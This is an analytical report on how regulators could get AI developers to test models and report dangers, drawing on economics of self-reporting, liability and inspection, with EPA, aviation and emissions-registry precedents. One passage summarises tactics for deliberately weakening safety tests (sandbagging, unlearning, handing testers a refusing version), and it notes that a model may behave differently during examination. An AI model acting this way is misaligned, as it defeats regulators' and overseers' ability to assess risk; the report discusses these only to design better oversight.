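Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms tested, it should also make them disclose everything they found. In practice, regulators know too little to specify tests well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous the smoke is.

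Golding found that a duty to test may raise or lower welfare, depending on whether the improvement in products justifies the cost of the tests. Testing all 1,000 models in the example would cost 50,000, as much as the models are worth. A regulator could avoid some of this waste by requiring tests only of the most capable models.

A harder problem is that a developer can obey a duty to test by testing badly. Larkfield had set its danger threshold at 60%, and its model scored 45% on dangerous chemistry at first and 70% after two weeks of work. If Larkfield had to report any score above 60%, it could stop after the first attempt and show the regulator a reassuring result, which is more useful to it than no result.

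*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company might deliberately weaken its tests. The company might put little effort into drawing out dangerous abilities, skip relevant tests or leave out key results. It might also make the model unlearn the relevant abilities, or give outside testers a weaker version or one trained to refuse. The paper calls this "sandbagging" too, although the company does it rather than the model. It presents these tactics as a research question for governments and does not measure how often companies use them.

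A minimum standard could specify how long testers must work, what tools and how many attempts the model gets, and which version they test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives some theoretical support for demanding standards. In the paper, sellers who don't know the quality of an asset choose how to test it and whether to publish the result. They are likely to choose simple pass/fail tests. Raising the standard for a pass gives buyers better information and reduces wasteful spending on tests.

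Effort is hard to specify. Two weeks of work by a skilled tester may reveal more than two months by an unskilled one, and methods that were thorough last year may miss what a new model can do. An outsider also needs records to check that the developer met the standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published AI test results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers none. The study covers public benchmarks, and developers may keep better records of their confidential safety tests, but readers of the published scores would struggle to judge how hard the testers had tried.

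### Registering tests in advance

Registration means telling someone about a test before running it. The main precedent is in medicine. Citeline's *The State of Global Clinical Trial Disclosure* (2023) quotes an international committee of medical journal editors' rule that journals should not consider a trial for publication unless researchers registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. If Larkfield had registered its 200 questions, its 60% threshold and its fortnight of work, it could not have quietly stopped at 45%, and the regulator would have known to expect a result.

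In the model of drug companies in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009), a compulsory register of trials can bring every result into the open even if publishing results is voluntary, because everyone knows which trials took place. But the register also deters companies from running trials. The same happens in the numerical example if outsiders can see who tested but cannot demand the result. They value a developer that tested and stays silent at 0, and one that didn't test at 50, so a test again brings no expected gain and nobody runs one. Unless developers have other reasons to test, registration discourages testing just as a duty to disclose does, so a regulator would need to combine it with a duty to test.

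Dahm and colleagues conclude that, in principle, a voluntary database of results works better without a compulsory register. They give the register qualified support when doctors cannot correctly predict whether companies will run trials. AI regulators probably cannot predict developers' testing decisions either, since they have much less experience of what developers normally test.

The economist Claudia Herresthal compares tests that a decision maker can observe with tests that an agent runs in secret. When their interests conflict strongly enough, both can do better with secret testing. When the conflict is milder, secrecy helps the agent and hurts the decision maker. Making tests visible is therefore not always an improvement, but the result doesn't establish whether the interests of AI developers and regulators conflict strongly enough for secrecy to benefit both.

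Enforcement has been a problem in medicine. In 2007, the US Congress began requiring companies to disclose trial results on a public register. According to Patel (2021), sponsors reported fewer than half of results on time and did not report nearly a third at all. Patel blames weak enforcement and describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a sponsor does best by staying silent while others disclose. Some sponsors may also manipulate the dates that determine when results are due. TranspariMED's *Investigation* describes a reporter's finding that the completion dates of several trials didn't fit with when they had stopped recruiting patients.

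AI tests would be easier to conceal than clinical trials. A trial involves patients, doctors and hospitals, but a developer can privately run a chemistry test on a model in an afternoon, see the result, and register only a version it expects to pass. Registration also does little to expose dangers that staff discover by accident.

AI researchers have begun to borrow registration and reporting practices from medicine. For studies of how much a model helps human participants, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, refers evaluators to existing registries and trial guidelines. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends advance registration for AI research generally, but notes that the field's publication venues did not require it and that registration can make projects longer and more stressful.

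### Penalties that depend on the evidence

A different approach is to leave testing to the developer and, if harm occurs, ask whether it had learned enough before launch. Poggi and Strulovici's *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) begins with litigation over lead paint in California. By their account, the court held that manufacturers knew or should have known about the dangers. Their model shows how a penalty could encourage a firm to find out about such dangers.

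The firm starts with a private estimate of the chance that its product is dangerous. It then gathers evidence, which costs money for as long as it continues. The evidence is noisy but tends to rise if the product is dangerous and fall if it is safe. The firm launches once the evidence is low enough, or gives up once it is too high. A dangerous product causes damage *L*, but the firm can pay at most *l*, which is less than *L*. The regulator can penalise the firm only after damage occurs, when it sees how strong the firm's evidence was at launch.

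The penalty rule is a schedule, set in advance, that lowers the penalty for harm when the evidence of safety at launch was stronger. The firm doesn't have to tell the regulator its initial estimate. Poggi and Strulovici prove that such a schedule can achieve anything a more elaborate scheme based on the firm's own report could.

They also find that firms with more reason to suspect their products are dangerous gather more evidence before launch. More testing is useful only if the product may be dangerous, since a firm certain its product was safe would launch at once. The finding depends on charging the firm only when harm occurs. If the regulator charged a fee at every launch, riskier firms might launch with less evidence than safer ones.

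Charging every firm the maximum penalty still leads to too little testing if

*l*/*π* < *L*/*β*

where *π* is the firm's profit from a harmless launch and *β* is the benefit to society. In words, the most the firm can lose, relative to its profit, is smaller than the damage relative to the social benefit. Suppose a developer would make $10 million and could pay at most $50 million, while society would gain $20 million or lose $1 billion. The left side is 5 and the right side is 50. Without further testing, the developer would launch at any risk below 20%, but society would want it to launch only below 2%.

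Suppose this developer currently puts the risk at 15%. Another test costs $5.5 million and has a five-in-six chance of lowering that estimate to 1%. Otherwise it raises the estimate to 85%, and the developer abandons the model. With a flat $50 million penalty, launching now is worth $2.5 million to the developer and testing first is worth about $2.42 million, so the developer launches without testing. If the penalty drops to $10 million for developers with strong evidence, testing first is worth $2.75 million, and the developer runs the test.

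In this illustrative example, reducing the penalty is a weak incentive to test. Cutting it by $40 million adds only about $0.33 million to the value of testing, because a developer with strong evidence will probably never pay it. If the test cost $6 million, even a penalty of zero would not be enough. The regulator would have to promise to pay the developer $20 million after a disaster as a reward for having tested well. Poggi and Strulovici's model allows such negative penalties, but it is hard to imagine a legislature agreeing to one.

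The rule also requires the regulator to see the evidence after the harm. A developer that could test privately and keep only the reassuring results would look more careful than it was. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, unless the law requires documentation, companies will tend to avoid recording dangers they could later be held accountable for. It therefore argues for requiring developers to produce records that outsiders can examine, so that a missing record would itself be a violation.

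## Can lighter penalties persuade developers to report problems?

A lighter penalty persuades a developer to report a problem if the developer expects reporting to do it less harm than staying silent and risking discovery. A regulator can often reduce the penalty enough to achieve this without making violations more attractive. But fines may be a small part of what a developer fears, and reducing them doesn't prevent a delayed launch or lost customers.

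### A discount that leaves deterrence unchanged

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reporting discount should be. In their model, a regulator examines each party with probability *p* and fines any violator it finds *s*, the most that a violator can pay. A violator that says nothing therefore faces an expected penalty of *ps*. The regulator then adds an offer: anyone who reports a violation pays a smaller fine, *r*, for certain, and escapes examination. A violator that cares only about its average loss will report if

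*r* ≤ *ps*

Suppose 100 developers are subject to a safety rule and 40 of them break it. The regulator examines 20% of developers, at $0.5 million each, and fines the violators it finds $10 million. A violator who stays silent therefore expects to lose $2 million, so the regulator sets the fine for violators who report themselves at $2 million.

| | Without self-reporting | With self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
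| Violators the regulator learns about | 8 | 40 |
| Fine for each | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total fines | $80 million | $80 million |
| Developers examined | 20 | 12 |
| Cost of examinations | $10 million | $6 million |

Developers weigh their gain from breaking the rule against an average loss of $2 million in both columns, so the same 40 break it. Nobody would report if the reporting fine were higher, and a lower fine would make breaking the rule cheaper. The regulator saves $4 million by not examining developers that have confessed. Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in this saving, but an AI regulator would probably care more about learning of 40 violations instead of eight.

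Lighter penalties are a poor substitute for an inspection budget. Under this scheme, all the violators have reported, so the regulator finds nothing in the 12 remaining examinations. If it concludes that they are a waste of money and stops them, the next violator has no reason to report.

When violations differ in seriousness, a developer might confess to a small one to avoid questions about a large one. Kaplow and Shavell find that the regulator should be most likely to examine those who report nothing and less likely to examine those who report serious violations, and that it should not examine those who report the worst ones. A developer that admits to a minor safeguard failure should still expect some chance of being examined.

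Handling costs and examiners' mistakes both reduce the savings. The regulator now has to pay to handle 40 cases instead of eight. In the example, the scheme stops saving money once each case costs more than $125,000 to process, which seems quite possible if experts have to study a model. If examiners overlook half the violations they look for, a violator who stays silent has only a 10% chance of paying the full fine, and the reporting fine has to fall to $1 million. Missed violations could matter a good deal for AI, because a model may behave differently during an examination.

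The savings also depend on how the regulator looks for violations. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police posted at a roadside, who have to stay there however many drivers confess. Inspectors stationed permanently at a developer would likewise have to stay after it reported a problem.

### Certainty, early repair and effort spent hiding

A $10 million fine might ruin a small developer. The developer might therefore rather pay $3 million for certain than take a 20% chance of losing $10 million, even though the gamble costs only $2 million on average. The regulator could then fine developers $3 million for violations they report themselves and deter violations just as strongly as before. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, society benefits because nobody who breaks the rule has to bear the risk of the larger fine. The largest AI developers would probably benefit little, because a $10 million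 fine would not ruin them.

Arun Malik also analysed self-reporting in 1993, independently of Kaplow and Shavell. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) summarises both papers as showing that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at a lower cost.

The economist Robert Innes added two further advantages. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) considers violations whose damage a firm can still clean up. Firms that report always clean up the damage, while firms that stay silent do so only if the authorities catch them. In the example, reporting would lead to 40 repairs instead of eight.

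An AI developer may be able to fix a model without attracting attention, by retraining it or adding a filter. In those cases, self-reporting adds less to safety than it would for a chemical spill, which is hard to clean up in secret. The report is still useful to other developers whose models may have the same fault.

The other advantage is that violators spend less on concealment, the subject of Innes (2001), *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*. Suppose a violator faces a $10 million fine and can spend $0.6 million to halve its chance of detection from 20% to 10%. Hiding then costs it $0.6 million plus a 10% chance of the fine, or $1.6 million on average. It will no longer pay $2 million to report, the average fine without concealment, but it will pay $1.6 million. A reporting penalty of $1.6 million deters violations as much as if the violator hid,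 without the wasted spending on concealment. For an AI developer, hiding might mean keeping test results out of written records, which also makes it harder for its own engineers to learn from them.

### When the fine is the smaller cost

Developers have more to lose than the fine. If a developer reports a dangerous result, the regulator may delay its launch and customers may hear about it. Let *K* be everything that reporting costs apart from the reporting fine. If the regulator discovers the problem by itself, the developer may lose contracts, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a model that people already use. Let *L* be everything that discovery costs apart from the full fine. The developer then reports if

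*r* + *K* ≤ *p*(*s* + *L*)

Suppose a developer that doesn't report a problem has a 20% chance of being caught, which would mean a $10 million fine and another $10 million in other costs. Reporting the problem would cost $5 million in delay and lost business. The expected cost of staying silent is 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. Reporting costs $5 million even if the regulator charges no fine, so the developer stays silent.

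| Detection probability | Average cost of silence | Highest reporting fine that works |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 million | None (even a zero fine fails) |
| 25% | $5 million | Zero |
| 30% | $6 million | $1 million |
| 40% | $8 million | $3 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million |

At a detection probability of 20%, the regulator could instead raise the full fine to $15 million, cut the cost of reporting by $1 million, or pay the developer $1 million to report. Even with the payment, the developer would lose $4 million overall, the same as its average loss from staying silent, so it would not be rewarded for breaking the rules. The main danger of paying is that some developers have much lower reporting costs than the regulator thinks and might profit from having a problem.

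The condition also explains why dangerous test results may be harder to obtain than confessions of wrongdoing. A developer that finds its model can help make a weapon may have broken no rule. If it also has no duty to report, *s* is zero, and the regulator has no fine to discount. With the other figures unchanged, the developer would report only if it thought the regulator had at least a 50% chance of finding out. A duty to report would let the regulator penalize silence and offer leniency to developers that comply.

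### Confidentiality and safe harbours

Confidentiality lowers *K*. Suppose $3 million of the developer's $5 million cost comes from publicity and $2 million from delay. If the regulator keeps the report secret, reporting costs only $2 million, and the developer will also accept a reporting fine of up to $2 million.

The promise of confidentiality works best if it covers only developers that come forward. If the regulator also keeps quiet about problems it discovers itself, developers have less to lose by not reporting. Suppose this would reduce the cost of being discovered, beyond the fine, from $10 million to $4 million. The highest fine for reported problems that would still persuade developers to report would then fall from $2 million to $0.8 million.

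Secrecy keeps customers from avoiding a dangerous product and other developers from looking for the same fault. Sharing different information with different audiences, as Kolt and colleagues propose, would limit these harms.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from particular legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, in this case reporting a problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI systems. Participants worried about what would happen to a developer, evaluator or government body that disclosed a danger before anyone had a remedy for it. They suggested that safe harbours could encourage early disclosure, and that without them people might have strong reasons to suppress information. This is expert opinion and not a test of whether safe harbours work,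 but it is consistent with making protection conditional on reporting.

The effect of a safe harbour depends on which costs it removes. A promise not to fine the developer sets *r* at zero, which is not enough to persuade the developer to report in the example above. A rule that also stopped plaintiffs from using the report in lawsuits would lower *K*, but it could leave people the model had already harmed without the evidence they need. A reasonable compromise might protect the report while leaving the developer liable for the harm.

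Delay is the hardest deterrent to remove, because the regulator may want reports so that it can delay launches. If it promised never to do so, developers would report more problems, but the regulator could do less about them. It could still reduce unnecessary delay by promising a decision within, say, two weeks, or by letting work continue on parts of the model that the problem does not affect.

### Reports from employees

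A company may stay silent even when one of its employees would be willing to talk. In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) study firms in which an employee can gain from an act that harms both the employer and society, such as skipping a time-consuming safety procedure. The employer can use pay to discourage the act, but tolerates it if prevention is too expensive. Employees who commit the act can confess before an accident happens. If they don't and there is an accident, the authority may audit the firm.

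Angelucci and Han conclude that the authority should reduce the employer's penalty when its employee confesses, but not remove it. Employers that tolerate misconduct then have a reason to encourage confession, and still have a reason to prevent it from happening in the first place. An employee who confesses should get a lower penalty than he could expect by staying silent, and none if he is indifferent to risk. This leniency makes misconduct more tempting to employees, but in the model it lets the authority increase deterrence without more audits, because employers consider employees' options when setting pay.

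Angelucci and Han recommend different treatment when the employer catches the employee and reports him. The employer should again get a partial reduction in its penalty, but the employee should get none, so that staying silent is riskier for him. They contrast this with practice in the United States and Europe, where schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, and schemes for individual employees are rare.

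The model fits an engineer who skips a safety check to finish early. It fits less well when the company benefits from hiding a dangerous result and the engineer who knows about it has done nothing wrong. That engineer doesn't need an amnesty but may need protection from dismissal.

Such employees also affect whether the company itself reports. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of finding a problem by itself, and a separate one-in-eight chance of hearing about it from an employee. The chance of detection rises to 30%. In the earlier example, that is enough to make the company report with a fine of up to $1 million. A channel for employees may therefore lead companies to report even if employees seldom use it.

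### When should inspectors come?

In practice, a developer can also delay its report, an option the analysis has so far left out. "Even delaying just a little while helps the firm economically," the management scholar Peng Sun says in ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018). Delay makes it harder for a regulator to limit the damage.

Kim (2015), in *Time to Come Clean?*, finds that surprise inspections are not always better than inspections on a fixed schedule. In Kim's model, a firm's production falls out of compliance at random moments, and the firm then chooses whether and when to tell the regulator.

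An illustrative example shows how fines and the timing of inspections can affect a developer's decision to report a problem. The fine is $6 million if the developer reports the problem and $10 million if an inspector finds it. Inspections happen every ten weeks on average, and the developer gains $0.5 million for each week it stays silent.

If inspections come as a surprise, with a 10% chance of one each week, waiting a week costs the developer $0.4 million on average (10% of the extra $4 million it risks). That is less than the $0.5 million it gains, so it waits. The calculation is the same every week, so it never reports, and the problem stays hidden for about ten weeks on average.

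If the developer knows the date of the inspection, it also waits at first, but reports just before the inspector arrives to pay the lower fine. A problem that could arise at any point in the ten weeks then stays hidden for about five weeks on average. If a week of silence is worth only $0.3 million, surprise inspections do better because the developer would report at once.

Kim also finds that firms may disclose only some of the time, and that the threat of larger penalties can then go together with more frequent inspections. Normally, a regulator that can impose larger penalties needs fewer inspections.

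Wang, Sun and de Véricourt (2016), in *Inducing Environmental Disclosures*, model a regulator that can change its reward for disclosure over time, using either a subsidy or a reduced fine. They find that costs to society are lowest when inspections follow a schedule and the reward is highest just after each inspection, then falls until the next. According to ESMT Berlin, the reward falls at a rate tied to what the firm can gain by waiting, and reaches zero when the inspector arrives.

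In the ten-week example, a developer gains $0.5 million for each week it stays silent about a problem. The fine for a problem the developer reports could therefore start at $1 million right after an inspection and rise by $0.5 million a week to $6 million. A developer that finds a problem in week 3 would pay $2.5 million if it reported the problem then. If it waited until week 9, it would gain $3 million from the delay, but its fine would rise by the same amount, to $5.5 million. If the fine rose slightly faster, the developer would lose money by waiting.

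The regulator in this model also orders firms to repair the damage. The amount of repair stays constant through the cycle if the regulator can pay subsidies. If it can't, it should vary the amount as a substitute for paying. Wang and colleagues also find that the regulator should inspect more often when penalties for hiding a problem are larger, as Kim also finds in the partial case, and when inspections are less accurate.

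This cycle may suit AI less well, because Sun's model deals with hazards outside the firm's control, such as equipment failures and natural causes. A developer has much more control over whether its model is dangerous and when it finds out. It could put off its most worrying tests until just after an inspection, when reporting is cheapest. It might also remove a troublesome version of a model before a scheduled visit, which would be harder to do with polluted soil. A regulator that announces its inspections would at least need to make developers keep old versions and test logs.

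### Paying for accurate reports

The schemes above reward a developer for admitting that a problem exists, but often the developer will only suspect one. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, study banks that each see part of a money-laundering network. The banks would catch more criminals by combining what they know, but a bank that reports a suspicion may face costly investigations, annoy its customers and reveal information to competitors. Each bank therefore has a reason to understate its suspicions.

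Their answer is to give banks credit according to how accurate their estimates turn out to be. The credit could take the form of lower regulatory penalties or better access to shared intelligence. They calculate it with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with what actually happened. One version is

score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the transaction was illegal and 0 if it was not. A bank that believes the chance is 70% will on average score 0.79 if it says so. It will score 0.75 if it says 50%, and 0.70 if it says 40%. Exaggeration doesn't help either, since a bank that says 90% will also average 0.75. Honesty gives the best average score whatever the bank believes.

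The "backfiring mandate" in the title is the idea that making firms share information can leave society worse off than no sharing. Banks that must share but gain nothing by being accurate may understate their suspicions. The combined system then learns from bad information, while everyone still bears the cost of running it.

The paper's results support a narrower claim than the title. The main proposition shows that *voluntary* sharing without rewards can be worse than no sharing when competition between banks is strong. It assumes that banks under a mandate report fully, and shows that a mandate can do worse than the scheme with rewards if competition is strong enough. In the simulations, the mandate did not backfire, but it raised welfare only from 54% of the best possible level with no sharing to 56%, compared with 87% under the scheme with rewards.

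In tests on artificial data, banks that shared mildly understated reports were no worse at detecting illegal transactions than banks that shared nothing. They missed 19.8% of illegal transactions, compared with 21.9% for banks working alone and 10.4% for banks that shared honestly. The researchers imposed the understatement themselves, so these figures don't show how much real banks would hold back.

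The reward scheme also needs conditions that AI regulation may not meet. The truth has to emerge later, whatever the bank reported. The cost of investigations has to depend mainly on all the banks' reports together, so that one bank gains little by understating its own, and no single bank can be dominant. But there are only a few leading AI developers, each would bear most of the consequences of its own report, and nobody may ever learn whether a dangerous ability would have led to harm.

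A scoring rule might work better for predictions that the regulator can check itself. Larkfield, the invented developer with the chemistry model, could state the chance that outside testers will get past its safeguards within a month, and the regulator could then hire the testers. But the credit for accurate predictions would have to be large. If Larkfield believes the chance is 70% and says 50%, its average score falls by only 0.04. If admitting to 70% would cost it $1 million in extra scrutiny, a perfect score would have to be worth at least $25 million for the credit to offset that cost.

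### Does leniency make violations cheap?

Lighter penalties for confessing will lead developers to break more rules if the regulator offers a larger discount than it needs to. Kaplow and Shavell's discount avoids this because the penalty for confessing equals the penalty a developer can expect, on average, if it stays silent.

The developer in the earlier example loses $4 million on average by staying silent. If reporting costs it only $1 million in delay and lost business, the regulator could fine reported violations $3 million and leave deterrence unchanged. Under a full amnesty, a violation would cost the developer $1 million instead of $4 million. If developers' gains from the violation are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, the share that commit it would rise from 60% to 90%. The regulator would hear about every violation, but there would be 50% more of them.

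A regulator can easily reduce penalties too far when some developers are much harder to catch than others. In *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, Innes (2000) concludes that the best policy persuades only violators with a high enough risk of detection to report. Suppose half of violators have a 30% chance of detection and half have a 5% chance, with a $10 million fine and no other costs. A reduced fine of $3 million for those who report would bring in the first half. To bring in the others as well, the regulator would have to lower the reduced fine to $0.5 million, which would cut the first half's penalty to a sixth of what it was.

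This is a serious limitation for AI because a moderate discount won't persuade developers to report the problems that a regulator is least likely to find, such as a dangerous experiment on an internal model. If the report shows how hard the problem would have been to detect, the regulator could do better by offering a large discount for internal problems and a small one for failures in a public product.

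The same reasoning applies to timing. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and shrink as they gather more. A developer that reported an escaped agent before the victim noticed would deserve a much larger reduction than one that reported it after the victim had announced the break-in.

The effect on compliance also depends on the market. Rablen and Samuel point out that earlier work assumed many small firms, and model an industry with only a few. They find that a regulator using self-reporting may choose a lower level of compliance than it would otherwise, depending on how concentrated the market is and whether large firms cost more to audit. One reason is that only firms that report no harm still need auditing, and better compliance means more of them. Self-reporting still makes society better off on balance in their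 model, but a regulator worried about catastrophic harm may not want to accept less safety to save money on enforcement.

Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, find that lower fines can improve compliance under plausible conditions when firms have to report their own pollution and the regulator has enforcement powers. This is probably because firms are more willing to admit a violation when the fine is low, and the regulator can then order them to stop. For an AI model that stays on sale for months, ending a violation early may matter more than deterring a few extra ones.

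Leniency is also less of a problem when a developer reports a problem it did not knowingly create. Penalties could deter a company from deliberately releasing a model without required safeguards. But a company that finds an unexpected danger through careful testing has done what the regulator wants, and fining it would mainly discourage testing.

Even Kaplow and Shavell's discount gives a developer no reason to look for problems it does not know about. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it has unknowingly broken a rule, and a test to find out costs $0.2 million. If it does not test, its expected penalty is 20% of $2 million, or $0.4 million. If it tests and the reporting fine is also $2 million, it expects to pay the same $0.4 million plus the cost of the test. The regulator would have to cut the reporting fine to $1 million for testing to break even. That is below the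 level that keeps deterrence unchanged, so the regulator has to accept somewhat weaker deterrence in return for more testing.

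## Has self-reporting worked in other regulated industries?

Self-reporting seems to have worked best where inspectors already visited companies and could punish what they found. Thousands of American facilities have reported their own environmental violations in return for lower penalties, and those with previously clean records seem to have polluted less afterwards. But when the US government let companies choose which greenhouse gas cuts to report, many claimed cuts while their total emissions rose. Most of the evidence is correlational, and little of it concerns problems as serious as those that worry AI regulators.

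### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995. According to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), the EPA reduces or waives the penalty if a facility promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. In return, it wants companies to audit themselves regularly, which could uncover violations that no inspector would find.

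The policy excludes some of the violations a regulator would most want to hear about. It doesn't cover violations similar to one the facility had in the past several years, or violations that caused serious harm or may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. An AI regulator that copied this wording might have nothing to offer Larkfield, the invented developer whose model could help people make toxic chemicals but had not yet harmed anyone.

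Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, or about 500 a year. Some had failed to report toxic emissions or label hazardous materials. Others had sent hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or had not installed legally required pollution controls. According to Toffel and Short, the economists Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested in 2004 that firms did not use the policy for significant violations because it was a bad deal. The theory of reporting discounts predicts this when a violation is expensive to admit and hard for the regulator to find.

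### Which facilities reported?

Short and Toffel built a dataset of disclosures under the policy for *Turning Themselves In*, a working paper on why companies report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. In one such initiative, the EPA invited small steel mills by letter to report violations before the agency and the states stepped up inspections. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

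This fits the theory that companies report when they think the regulator will probably find out anyway. But the correlation could have other causes. Inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect violations, so the facilities they visit most may have more violations to report. An inspection can also alert managers to a problem they didn't know about.

Stretesky and Gabriel's comparison, summarised by Toffel and Short, deals with part of this difficulty because every company in it had broken the Clean Air Act. Companies in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to have disclosed the violation themselves than to have waited for regulators to find it. However, criminologists who examined the Audit Policy in 2006 found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to use it. The threat of inspection could plausibly explain the disclosures,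 but none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

Short and Toffel also looked at two kinds of state law that resemble the safe harbours proposed for AI. Immunity laws protect companies from penalties for violations they disclose, while privilege laws keep their internal audits out of legal proceedings. The researchers found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that privilege did. A promise not to punish developers may therefore encourage disclosure more than a promise to keep their reports out of court, although privilege may have an effect that the study didn't detect.

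AI lacks most of the conditions behind these disclosures. The EPA oversees thousands of broadly similar facilities, defines violations in its rules, and conducts routine inspections. There are only a few leading AI developers, a dangerous test result may not break any rule, and no AI regulator in 2026 has an inspection programme on the EPA's scale. However, AI regulators deal repeatedly with the same companies, so developers have some reason to protect their relationship with them.

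### Did the facilities that reported improve?

Toffel and Short used Clean Air Act enforcement records to study what happened after facilities disclosed violations. In the 2007 version of their paper, they reported that regulators inspected these facilities less often, especially those with good past records, and that the facilities' compliance improved.

The improvement is hard to interpret because if inspectors visit a facility less often, or treat it more leniently for reporting its own violations, they will record fewer violations even if nothing else has changed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) therefore examined abnormal events that release toxic pollution, a measure that depends less on inspectors' judgement. These events declined on average at facilities that had committed to policing themselves. The paper found strong evidence of a decline at facilities with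 clean past records, but none at facilities with worse records. Regulators significantly reduced their scrutiny only of the facilities with clean records.

Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a facility was policing itself effectively, and moved enforcement effort elsewhere. The later behaviour of the facilities that self-reported suggests that this was reasonable on average.

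The studies don't establish that reporting caused the improvement. A company that hires a better environmental manager may disclose more violations and also have fewer accidents. If so, disclosure would help a regulator identify well-run facilities without making any facility safer.

In the 2008 version of their paper, Toffel and Short explain why a disclosure might be more informative than joining an ordinary voluntary programme. Almost any company can easily sign a code of conduct, so signing one doesn't distinguish good companies from bad. Running regular audits and admitting a violation is harder. They cite Darnall and Sides's review of many studies, which found that companies in voluntary environmental programmes did not improve more than companies outside them.

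Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections can also backfire. In a theoretical model, Stafford (2008) finds that lenient future enforcement leads companies to audit more and to disclose and repair more accidental violations. Under reasonable conditions, though, companies may substitute this self-policing for deliberate compliance. A factory that has reported a small leak and expects fewer inspections for two years might put off replacing an expensive filter.

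A regulator could limit this problem by relaxing scrutiny only for companies with good records, as regulators did in Toffel and Short's study. This is harder with AI, because a developer's good record on earlier models may be weak evidence about a new model with abilities the earlier ones lacked.

### What aviation reports can show

In US aviation, workers can report safety problems to an agency that has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, launched the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975 and soon arranged for NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can tell NASA about mistakes, hazards and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

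A pilot who reports can also gain some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns from another source that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days, and the violation must have been inadvertent. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot is unqualified. It also doesn't cover pilots the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years.

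The FAA has a self-reporting programme for companies, separate from the one that protects individuals. Under it, an airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the agency finds it, and then fixes the cause. An AI developer's position is closer to that of an airline than to that of an individual.

It is hard to say how much NASA's programme has improved safety. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 report by Congress's audit office, which found that almost 30 years after the programme began, the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of its overall effectiveness. The office found a similar gap at the US workplace safety agency, which had exempted companies with good safety programmes from routine inspections since 1982.

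The number of reports can't show whether reporting has made flying safer, because it depends on crews' willingness to report as well as on the number of incidents. Suppose crews report 10% of 1,000 near misses one year and 20% of 800 the next. Reports would rise from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer near misses. A fall in accidents doesn't show that reporting worked either, since aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved over the decades.

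Reports are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. A single account of two pilots misreading the same runway sign shows that the sign can confuse people. AI developers could similarly learn from the near misses that US agencies asked them to share in October 2026.

AI developers share some of the aviation industry's interest in avoiding accidents, because a disaster at one developer could damage public trust in all of them. But a pilot who makes a serious mistake may die in the crash, while many of the people an AI system harms will have no connection with its developer. Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a description of the break-in at Hugging Face would have pointed to only a few developers even with OpenAI's name removed.

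### Selective reporting of greenhouse gases

The US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could record reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions, but it had much weaker safeguards against misleading reports. The department established the registry in 1994 after a 1992 law called for it, according to its *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006).

To check electricity companies' claims against their actual emissions, the economists Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon compared eight years of reports to the registry with detailed fuel-use data that the companies had to file with another federal agency. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an early version of the work. Actual emissions had increased in 323 of the 550 reports, or 59%.

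Lyon said the companies were not lying. The rules let them report reductions from individual projects and leave out the rest of the company. They could also measure reductions against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure.

An invented electricity company shows how this works. It emits 102 million tonnes this year.

| Starting point | Emissions then (million tonnes) | Change since then |
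|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 90 | +12 |
| 1988 | 96 | +6 |
| 1989 | 104 | −2 |
| 1990 | 100 | +2 |
| Average of the four years | 97.5 | +4.5 |

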